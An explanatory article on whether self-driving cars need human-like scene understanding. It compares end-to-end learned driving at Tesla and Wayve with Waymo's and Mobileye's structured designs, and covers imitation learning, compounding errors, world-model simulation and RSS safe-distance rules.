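# Do self-driving cars need to understand the road as people do? Driving performance, scene understanding and reliability in unusual conditions

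## How an automated car turns sensor data into driving

An automated car uses sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of a human driver. Universities were building such cars in the 1980s, and companies now run them as a business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered taxi rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Tesla sells a system that steers and brakes while the owner keeps watch. Both companies' cars have cameras. Waymo's also have radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Whatever sensors a car has, its software must turn their readings into a steering angle and a speed many times a second.

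People drive using knowledge that often has little to do with cars. A driver knows what a delivery is, why a child runs after a ball and what a police officer means by a raised palm. Researchers and companies disagree about how much of that knowledge a machine needs, especially when conditions are unusual. The disagreement starts with the software, which has two broad designs.

### A pedestrian beside a parked van

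A car is travelling at 40 km/h on a city street. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb 25 metres ahead, and a woman is walking beside it towards the lane.

A modular system splits the work among separately built parts, and engineers define what each part passes to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order, in which the software locates the car on a map, finds the objects around it, forecasts their movements, plans a path and carries it out.

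In this scene, *detection* searches the camera images and laser measurements for known types of object and draws a three-dimensional box round each one, here a stationary vehicle and a pedestrian. *Tracking* matches the boxes from one moment to the next to establish that this is the same pedestrian and that she is moving at 1.4 metres a second. *Prediction* uses that history to forecast the next few seconds and gives each forecast a probability, perhaps 70% that she stops at the edge of the van and 30% that she carries on into the lane. *Planning* uses the forecasts, the map and the traffic rules to choose a path and a speed. The car will reach the van in about two and a quarter seconds, long enough for the woman to walk three metres. Moderate braking (4 metres per second squared) needs about 15 metres to stop the car, so it must begin in less than a second if the car is to stop before the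 van. *Control* then converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure.

Everything that passes between these parts is explicit. After a near miss, an engineer can check the log to see whether the detector missed the woman, the forecast underestimated the chance that she would step out, or the planner allowed too much risk. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, count this traceability as a major advantage of the design. They also describe a drawback, which is that information is lost between the parts. A box holds a type, a size, a position and little else, so the later parts cannot recover the direction of the woman's gaze or the parcel in her arms. The detector's uncertainty is often lost at the same point. In their example, a ball rolls into the road. On a residential street a child may follow it and the car should slow down, while on a highway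 hard braking may cause a worse crash than hitting the ball. To get both cases right, one team must add "ball" to the list of detectable objects and another must give it a different penalty in each setting, and this work must be repeated for every such object.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that engineers train as a whole. It takes in camera images and produces a path, usually as a series of points that the car should occupy over the next few seconds. The network represents the scene internally as layers of numbers, and nobody has assigned any of them to "pedestrian" or "van". In the street scene, the model might produce a path along which the car slows and drifts left, and the log of the simplest such system would contain the images, the path and nothing readable in between. However, the network can use any cue that helps, such as the woman's feet showing beneath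 the van before the rest of her comes into view. Tampuu and colleagues mention a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network can learn to react to the reflection, which a list of object positions would leave out.

Few current end-to-end systems do without intermediate outputs entirely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many influential models keep structured ones. UniAD, a research system from 2023, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts, but its designers organised all of those tasks to improve the final plan. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has argued that the phrase describes a way of training and does not specify the architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's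 *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that uses both learned lists of numbers, which flow between its components, and explicit objects and road layout that engineers can check. An end-to-end car's log may therefore include the label "pedestrian" or not, depending on which outputs its builders chose to add.

### How a network learns to drive

Most end-to-end models begin with imitation learning. Engineers record sensor data and a human driver's actions at each moment, then adjust the network to minimize the average gap between its output and the driver's action. If drivers in the recordings slowed for people beside parked vans, the network will tend to slow as well.

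The averaging is a problem because most driving is uneventful. Tampuu and colleagues warn that a model can improve its average by copying the easy, common cases more exactly while getting worse at the rare, hard ones, and they cite work in which more training data made a model generalise less well. Recordings also contain many coincidences. A network may have learned to slow for the van, for the woman or for some feature of the streets where vans tend to park, and we cannot tell which from its average score. Once the model is in control, its small errors also lead the car into positions that the human drivers never recorded. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, conclude that imitation gives a model a good sense of normal driving but cannot by itself keep it safe when conditions change.

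Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model drives, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hitting the woman would carry a large penalty, and passing the van smoothly would earn a small reward. Most of this training happens in simulation, because a model may need millions of attempts and can't be allowed to learn about collisions on a public street. Waymo, for example, says it trains its driving software with rewards and penalties in a simulator. Xu and colleagues point to two weaknesses. First, safety, comfort, speed and legality have to be combined into a single score, and the wrong balance teaches bad driving. A car rewarded too much for progress squeezes past the woman, while one rewarded too little stops behind every van. Second, a model that does well in simulation may do worse on real streets.

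Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the two methods as successive phases, with imitation providing a competent baseline and reinforcement covering the dangerous cases missing from the recordings. They suggest that the second phase could take a car beyond human standards because it rewards safety rather than resemblance to a human driver. They accept that the scoring, the realism of the simulator and the available computing power all limit this.

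### Unfamiliar input and the limits of a design

Engineers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, imagines a model trained only on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain falls between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, so the model has no basis for any response. Common sights can also be missing from training data. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

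Such gaps are hard to close because of the long tail of rare situations. If there were 100,000 kinds of odd situation on the road and each turned up once in ten million miles on average, a car would meet one of them about every hundred miles. Yet a training log of a million miles would contain only about one kind in ten. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a pattern that worries Koopman, who compares training data to a million lottery tickets, a sample that sounds large but probably includes no grand prize. Severe crashes, the events that matter most, are also rare per mile.

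Developers respond in part by restricting where and when a car drives. They design the system for a set of conditions called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists geography, time of day, environmental conditions, and road and traffic features among the possible limits. A taxi service, for example, might cover one city and suspend rides in snow. The car can still meet situations within this domain that are unlike anything in its training data, such as a flooded underpass in the approved city on an approved day.

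Driving systems also differ in who is responsible when the software fails. With driver assistance, a person must supervise at all times. Under Tesla's FSD (Supervised), as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, the driver picks a destination and the system handles steering, speed, lanes and intersections, while the driver watches the road and takes over at once if the system hesitates or makes an error. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within its domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the industry's numbered levels, reserves that name for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must still take over on request. At Level 4, the car must reach a safe state without a person taking over, though it may use remote assistance, in which people elsewhere respond to its queries. An error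 that a supervising driver would correct can therefore cause a collision in a car without one.

Regulators are moving toward judging driverless systems by their performance. In June 2026, a United Nations forum backed rules under which such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must support that claim with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The rules are still a draft. They will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

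### Three meanings of "human-like understanding"

Whether a car needs human-like understanding to meet such a standard depends on which of three things "human-like understanding" means.

Understanding the road as people do can mean representing what people represent: objects, intentions, causes and rules. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley made this more concrete in work on pilots and other operators by dividing situation awareness into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as a van, an open side door and a woman with a parcel. The second is comprehending what those things mean together, in this case that the woman is making a delivery and thinking about her parcel. The third is projecting what may happen next, for instance that she may step backwards into the lane to shut the door. The classical modular system has separate parts for perceiving and projecting but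 none for comprehending. Any comprehension it has is spread across object types, forecasting models and planning rules. An end-to-end model may or may not have such comprehension, and its design alone does not determine which.

Understanding the road can also mean generalising as people do, so that the system acts sensibly in situations it has never met. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He might have driven between them, but he slowed because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a thin cable leash, which he could not see at first and which his car would have snagged. He had no rule for this situation. A car that also slowed would have generalised well, regardless of what its network represented.

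It can also mean that people can see why the system acted as it did. Modular systems do well by this measure, but human drivers often do not. Tampuu and colleagues observe that people can drive a route and remember very little of it afterwards, and take this as a sign that much of driving is closer to reflex than to reasoning.

A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a network might represent intentions in a form that no engineer has decoded. A rule such as "stop at stop signs, then proceed when clear" is easy to read but fails in a case that Koopman describes.

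A car approaches a stop sign and a person with a hand on its pole. If the person is a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding up a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow". A detector would report a person, a pole and a stop sign in both cases, and all three are common in training data. Yet a car that mistakes the worker for a pedestrian may drive into a work zone, perhaps against oncoming traffic, and one that makes the opposite mistake will keep waiting for a fixed sign to turn.

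In Endsley's terms, a bare list of objects covers only perception. It doesn't show whether a person with a hand on a sign is holding it or leaning on it. The clues are indirect: high-visibility clothing, the type of pole, whether its base rests on the roadway or stands beside it, and roadworks that may be hidden round a corner. A detailed map could show where the permanent signs are, if the car has one and it is up to date. Engineers could solve this case by adding "hand-held" as an attribute of signs, but Koopman gives other examples. A school crossing guard's stop paddle applies when the guard extends it but not when it hangs at the guard's side, and a student may have a stop sign printed on a backpack. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, whose system does represent objects explicitly, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.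 An end-to-end model needs no such list, but it does need training that teaches it to distinguish a person holding a sign from one leaning on it.

There are four main views on how to do this. The first is that a network can learn all it needs from enough driving data. The second is that the system needs explicit objects, maps and independent checks. The third is that rare situations require human-like reasoning. The fourth is that engineers should expect failures of understanding and design around them, with limits, safe stops and remote help. Most companies combine elements of several views. Waymo (2026), for example, rejects the pure end-to-end design as a black box, but its cars rely on a large learned network, a model trained on images and language to handle unusual scenes, and a separate check on every proposed path.

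## The case for learning to drive from driving data alone

Tesla and Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, have made the fullest case for learning to drive from driving data alone. Both accept that driving takes understanding. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that a car has to understand the world and what other people are going to do. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Sequoia Capital in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that every drive contains something new, so a car must reason about things missing from its training data. But both companies reject the idea that engineers should write this understanding by hand. They expect a large network to acquire whatever understanding driving requires, because the network could not drive well without it.

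### Judgments that are hard to write down

Elluswamy often uses the example of a puddle. A Tesla on a two-way road comes to a large puddle and has to enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. An engineer can write rules against entering that lane and against driving through puddles, but someone must then decide how much risk to take to avoid the puddle. The answer depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the road is visible. In his clip, the view is clear and the car drives around the puddle. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and argues that a network learns people's values by training on their driving. He said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that a modular system Tesla once worked on was easier to debug, but that the team found it very hard to write code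 for ordinary decisions such as how early to brake, because the right answer changes with speed and situation.

Elluswamy also objects to the interfaces between modules. In one of his clips, a Tesla waits for some chickens to cross, including a straggler. In another, geese are standing on the road, and the car backs up and drives around them. The birds' legs show which of them mean to cross. Elluswamy jokes that a modular system would need a chicken-leg detector, and then a forecast based on its output. Tampuu and colleagues described the same loss of information between modules, and Elluswamy adds that uncertainty is just as hard to pass along. Tesla chose these clips and gives no count of similar encounters that went badly, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

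End-to-end training also lets engineers optimise the whole system for driving. The training software calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the final error in steering and speed, then changes the number to reduce that error. These calculated effects, called gradients, "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Elluswamy puts it. A detector trained separately learns to match boxes that people have drawn around objects, and a half-metre error in a box usually counts the same whether the vehicle inside is parked across a field or about to pull out.

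Elluswamy's broadest argument is that Tesla is "on the right side of the bitter lesson". The phrase refers to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made early gains by building human knowledge into their programs, but then lost to general methods of search and learning that kept improving as computing power grew. Sutton's point was mainly about computation, and Elluswamy extends it to larger networks, more data and more rewards.

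Driving differs from those fields in ways that weaken the analogy. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator. Kendall accepts that this matters, and says that a perfect driving simulator would amount to solving self-driving. Errors are also more serious in driving. A car that crashes on one trip in a thousand is unusable, even though a chess program with the same rate of losses would be a superb player.

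### From two billion tokens to two numbers

The woman beside the van shows how understanding might emerge from training. If the recordings contain thousands of people next to parked vehicles, and drivers braked harder for those with their backs to the traffic, a network that treats all these people alike will brake too much for some and too little for others. It can reduce its error by developing an internal quantity that tracks which way a person is facing. Nobody has to define that quantity or label it "attention". Training should produce such a quantity for any feature of a scene that affects how people drive, if the recordings contain enough cases and the network is large enough.

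In Elluswamy's most impressive example, a car ahead of a Tesla starts to skid, turning more sharply than a lane change requires. The Tesla brakes at roughly 4 metres per second squared while the other car is still moving out of its path, before that car hits the barrier and comes back towards the lane. A rule that checked for vehicles on a collision course would have reacted later. However, the clip doesn't show whether the network foresaw the rebound. It may simply have learned to associate skidding cars with hard braking, which would have worked equally well here.

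Learning the right associations between a network's input and its driving commands is hard because the input is so large. Software splits the input into small pieces called tokens. Elluswamy gives an example, which he says is not Tesla's exact configuration, of a car with seven or eight 5-megapixel cameras. It keeps 30 seconds of history, since a driver at a stop sign must remember who arrived first. This produces about two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration, on a computer that fits in the car. He estimates that the best language models handle one or two million tokens at once, and they run in data centres.

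With so many inputs, many patterns in the recordings will coincide with braking. Elluswamy's June 2026 talk of the same title gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and Elluswamy treats it as a central problem because the network has to learn the actual reason for braking, such as the turn signal on the car in front.

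One remedy is to make the network produce more than two numbers. Tesla says its model can also output vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and explanations in plain language. The reconstruction uses Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that software can render from any angle. Conventional versions can take half an hour to process a clip, while Elluswamy says Tesla's takes hundreds of milliseconds. Because the same network produces these outputs and the driving commands, learning that a patch of pixels belongs to a solid vehicle should make it less likely to base its steering on coincidences in the training data.

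The extra outputs also help engineers find faults. If a car parks too close to another, an engineer can check whether the reconstruction put the other car in the wrong place. If a car drives around cones into a closed road, a written explanation may show whether the model recognised the closure. The car has no time to generate all these outputs constantly, so engineers can use them in training and detach them on the road. Wayve's Lingo, a vision-language-action model (a network that takes in images and text and outputs both driving actions and words), serves a similar purpose. Kendall imagines regulators asking it questions, and he considers it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code.

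An accurate reconstruction shows that the network had the information, but not that the steering command depended on it. Elluswamy therefore overreaches when he says that such traces allow guarantees about rare situations.

### Choosing recordings and simulating new ones

Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce roughly 500 years of driving a day. Most of it is dull and Tesla could not store it all, so software in the cars looks for recordings worth keeping. It uses explicit conditions, small networks that detect particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the driving model predicted and what happened. Scenes worth keeping include school buses and crossing fire engines. Human knowledge of the road therefore still enters the system through the choice of training data.

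Wayve has no comparable fleet of customers' cars. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that its tens of petabytes of data come mostly from its own chauffeurs and safety drivers, and partly from delivery vans run by companies such as Asda and Ocado. Kendall considers variety more important than volume. He says that with unlimited data, a driving model would be little more than a lookup table, and nobody could afford to build it. Wayve's software groups similar recordings to find unusual ones, and its engineers focus training on scenes that the model handles badly.

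Both companies cite driving in new countries as evidence that their networks generalise. Elluswamy says that Tesla's first release in China was trained without Chinese data. Kendall reports that when Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of American data to come within 10% of its best performance, and then less data for each new market. He divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility, which includes navigation and the meaning of signs. He says that safety and flow carried over almost unchanged, but utility did not. For example, turning right at a red light is normal in much of the United States but generally illegal in Germany, and skill at avoiding other cars doesn't help a network follow the right rule. These are the companies' own accounts. If Kendall's is accurate, the handling of moving objects transfers best and knowledge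 of local conventions transfers worst.

To cover situations that the recordings lack, both companies train a second network, a world model, to act as a simulator. The driving network takes in video and produces an action. The world model then predicts the video that should follow from that action and the past video. Tesla can train both networks on the same recordings, and even recordings of bad driving are useful for training the world model, because it only has to learn what happens next. Engineers then connect the two networks in a loop, so that each action changes the next scene.

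Elluswamy describes replaying an old failure in which a Tesla passed too close to a person walking a dog and the driver intervened. In the simulation, newer software gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also alter a recording so that a car that stayed in its lane cuts across instead. Elluswamy mentioned in passing that the generated street in the dog-walking replay had lost its stop sign. That didn't matter for a test about a pedestrian, but it would invalidate a test about right of way.

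Wayve builds a family of world models called GAIA, and a version became available for validating driving systems in December 2025 (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). Kendall also credits world models with improving the driving itself. He says that Wayve's cars edge forward at corners where their view is blocked until they can see, and slow down in fog. Learning to predict the next few seconds could lead a network to do both, but so could plain imitation, since human drivers do these things too.

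### Earlier systems, from ALVINN to NVIDIA

The basic idea dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 29 units. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and coarse laser range data, and chose a steering direction. After training on simulated road images, it drove a converted van along a 400-metre path on campus at about half a metre per second.

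In 2016 researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a much larger network on about 72 hours of human driving. It steered from camera images alone and learned to recognise the outline of the road without anyone labelling the road in those images. NVIDIA reported that the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical test drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. Like ALVINN, it only steered, whereas today's networks must also control speed and deal with other road users. ALVINN and NVIDIA's network both learned by *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning.

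### How small errors compound

The classic objection to behaviour cloning is that its errors compound. After a small error puts the car in a position that isn't in the recordings, the network is more likely to make another, which takes the car even further from the situations it was trained on. Ordinary prediction tasks, such as labelling photographs, don't have this problem because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next.

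In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell set an upper bound on the expected number of bad steps that compounding errors can cause. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, measured in situations that the human driver would encounter, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the car never recovers from an error, so a single error can lead to as many as T bad steps. Since an error can occur at any of the T steps with probability ε, the expected number of bad steps can reach εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 bad steps. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1. Elluswamy says Tesla's model issues 36 commands a second, so 100 steps would take less than three seconds.

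The bound describes the worst case, but a car that can recover from its errors does much better. If each error took five steps to correct, the expected cost in this example would be about 0.5. Most replies to the objection are ways of teaching a network to recover.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy for compounding errors in 2011, called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The network drives, and an expert records what it should have done in each situation, including those it reached by mistake. Engineers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. If experts can recover from the errors quickly, the expected total error grows roughly in line with T, the number of steps in the drive, instead of T². This method requires letting a partly trained network make mistakes. On public roads, the nearest equivalent is recording a safety driver taking over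 and recovering from the error.

Engineers can also simulate the mistakes. Pomerleau later shifted and rotated ALVINN's camera images so that the van seemed to be off course, and paired each altered image with the steering that would bring it back. NVIDIA got a similar effect from two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right of the central one. This works well for keeping to a lane but helps less in traffic, because shifting an image cannot show how a cyclist would have reacted to a car a metre closer.

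Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch more directly because the network trains on situations that its own actions produce. Elluswamy acknowledged in 2025 that just training on more human driving can give excellent results in open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recording, without producing a car that drives well. Tesla's simulator now penalises collisions, using either a learned model or an explicit collision check. Researchers outside the two companies use the same approach. OpenDriveLab rebuilds scenes in which a model failed, generates harder variations and trains the model on them. The research blog kashyap7x describes a network that began with imitation, trained on simulated near misses and then drove 200 km in Shanghai without human intervention. That distance is too short to show much about rare events, but a car whose errors compounded as the worst case allows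 would have needed intervention much sooner.

Compounding error is therefore a strong argument against pure imitation, but a much weaker one against end-to-end networks in general. The replies still leave the companies dependent on their simulators, because a network can learn to recover only from situations included in its training.

### What Tesla and Wayve now operate

Most Tesla cars that use this technology still have a supervising driver. In June 2026 Elluswamy said Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. He also claimed that, over more than 10 billion miles, driving with the software was twice as safe as driving manually. However, a person was responsible for watching the road for nearly all of those miles.

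Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. The company removed safety operators from its taxis in Austin in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. It was only in August that Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the whole fleet there appeared to be running without them. In November, Tesla extended public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from Austin to Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

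Tesla says its taxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) adds that the service covers only parts of each city, mainly uses low-speed routes and mostly avoids highways. Tesla expects that customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside these zones. Tesla therefore relies on limits on where its cars drive as well as on the generality of its network.

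Wayve carries the public only with a safety driver behind the wheel. It began offering these rides in London through Uber on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, the two companies had authorisation for 15 vehicles. During a press demonstration, the newspaper reported, an operator briefly took over at an intersection. Kendall described driverless operation in every vehicle as "clearly the steady state of where we're going" in Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026), but at the London launch neither Wayve nor Uber could give a date for it.

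## The case for explicit objects, maps and independent checks

By August 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 driverless rides a week in 11 cities, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla*. Its cars depend on large learned networks, as Tesla's and Wayve's do, but the company does not let a network drive unchecked. Waymo and Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells chips, maps and driving software to carmakers, both combine learned models with parts that engineers can test individually: explicit objects, detailed maps, and separate software that can reject a dangerous path.

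### Inside Waymo's system

In December 2025 Waymo described the network behind its cars, which it calls the Waymo Foundation Model. The network has three main parts.

The *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It matches laser measurements to the camera pixels that show the same spot. In the scene with the parked van, this would let it locate the van and the woman precisely and output them as explicit objects. It also produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than set by an engineer. According to Understanding AI, these probably resemble the embeddings in MoST, a 2024 Waymo research system that computes one list for each object. If so, some of the woman's numbers might reflect the position of her head and arms, which a plain box leaves out.

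The *driving VLM* is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, then adapted it with its own driving data. The VLM interprets rare scenes, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire. Even if the lanes around the vehicle are clear, the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car directly, so the VLM only supplies hints.

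The *world decoder* takes in the output of the other two parts. It forecasts what other road users will do, maps the road and proposes a path for the car.

Like Tesla, Waymo trains the whole network end to end, so the encoder learns which details to keep. But while the car is driving, the network also produces structured outputs, including objects, their semantic attributes (such as whether a van's door is open) and a road graph of the lanes and how they connect. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder found all of it. The same outputs feed Waymo's simulator and help score the driving.

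The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of these "teachers", a process called distillation. The onboard student has the same three-part structure but only approximates its teacher, so good results from the large model don't guarantee that the small one will drive well.

Finally, a separate validation layer in the car checks every path the network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it is unclear how independent it is, because the layer is also based on AI and the world decoder supplies some of the signals for validation. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, a mistake in the decoder could affect both the path and the check.

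### Waymo's claim about pure end-to-end systems

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a blog post from August 2026, defends this design. Waymo once had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and found that the collection became unmaintainable as it grew. It now prefers a few large models, but not a single black box. It calls the validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars.

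In several lessons about evaluation, Waymo argues that simulated traffic must react to the car, that a separate AI "Critic" must look for bad driving, and that people must still judge whether new software is ready. In the last lesson, a clear criticism of Tesla's strategy, Waymo describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit", because a supervising human may compensate for problems that only appear when the car is fully responsible.

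Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, went further in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He explained that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot discard a bad output and try again.

Waymo published no threshold, test or failure rate with this claim. Waymo (2025) had earlier described twelve criteria for deciding whether its software is ready for the road, but Thirumalai did not tie his claim to any of them. EMMA, a 2024 Waymo research model that went directly from camera images to a planned path, offers some indirect support. Its developers reported that its spatial reasoning was weak and that it needed a lot of computing power. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that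 such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. However, EMMA was an early prototype, and we can infer little from its weaknesses about what Tesla or Wayve can build in 2026.

Waymo also has a commercial reason to make the claim. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with years of driverless testing. Waymo's best evidence is its own record, which it says includes far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. But that record reflects the performance of the whole system, including the sensors, maps and limits on where the cars drive, so it cannot show how much the structured outputs or the validation layer contribute.

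### Mobileye's argument from two kinds of error

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, give a more general reason for building in structure. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they distinguish *bias*, the error that arises when a learned system cannot represent something that matters, from *variance*, the error that arises when it fits its training data but fails on new cases. They accept that an explicit list of road users, lanes and obstacles adds bias, because it may leave out something important. But they argue that it also reduces variance, because each part of the system has a simpler problem to learn and needs much less data.

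They give the example of a tractor. A car's camera will often record tractors at the side of the road but rarely directly in front of the car. A network trained only on driving commands learns almost nothing from a tractor at the roadside, because the human driver didn't react to it. A network that must also label every vehicle learns from tractors in both positions. This is a good argument for training with explicit objects, but Tesla can accept it because it already trains its network to output them.

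Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's other argument is about how long it takes to fix rare failures one by one. Suppose that a million cars each drive for an hour a day, and that there are a thousand rare situations the software can't handle, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. The fleet then has about one failure a day, or one per million hours. The target in Mobileye's work with carmakers is one per ten million hours, so engineers would have to fix 900 of the thousand situations. They estimate that this would take about three years, but it would take more than six, because failures occur less often as situations are fixed.

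Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua admit that nobody knows how rare situations are distributed. The calculation also applies to any system that engineers repair in this way, including Mobileye's, so it favours structure only if structure makes the initial list shorter. In 2026 they added a theorem about why more data reduces error so slowly, but they still call scaling necessary in *Driving The Long Tail* (2026).

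Structure also changes where engineers make mistakes. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those recordings from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this moves hand-written rules from the driving software into the software that selects the data, where bugs may be harder to find. They prefer to use an exact calculation wherever one exists, just as it is better for a chatbot to use a calculator than to learn long multiplication.

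### A rule for following distance

One such calculation is the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an explicit set of rules for any automated car that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate through test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore looked for rules they could prove were safe.

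RSS expresses five common-sense principles mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It should not assume that others will give way, and it should take care where visibility is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must. These principles are meant to keep the car from ever *causing* a crash. No rule can keep it out of every crash, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

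For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, and vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. b_max is the hardest the front car is expected to brake. If the result is negative, d is zero.

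The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance from this total. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 43 metres, or just over two seconds of driving at that speed.

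If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Since d allows for the worst case, the cars cannot collide. A self-driving car can calculate such a limit separately for each neighbour and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm that this car-following rule prevents collisions within its mathematical model.

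The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Setting b_max very high would remove that risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. In the example, the gap would grow to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. Although the rules are explicit, choosing those values still requires a judgment about how much risk to accept.

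### What a checker can miss

The safe distance also depends on the state of the road. On a wet surface where both cars can brake only half as hard, the safe gap in the example rises from 43 metres to 76. The 2017 paper allows different values for rain, ice and snow, but the car has to recognise those conditions to choose the right values. If it mistakes ice for dry asphalt, it will apply the formula correctly and still leave too small a gap.

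Floodwater is harder still. Suppose the road ahead is under half a metre of water and has no other cars on it, so the rule for following other cars does not apply. If the system's representation does not include deep water, the checker will approve a path straight through it, because the path stays on the road, hits no object and obeys the speed limit. Engineers can add standing water and an estimate of its depth to the representation, but they must think of it first. They must also think of the road worker's stop sign, which a checker without a "hand-held" label would treat as a fixed one.

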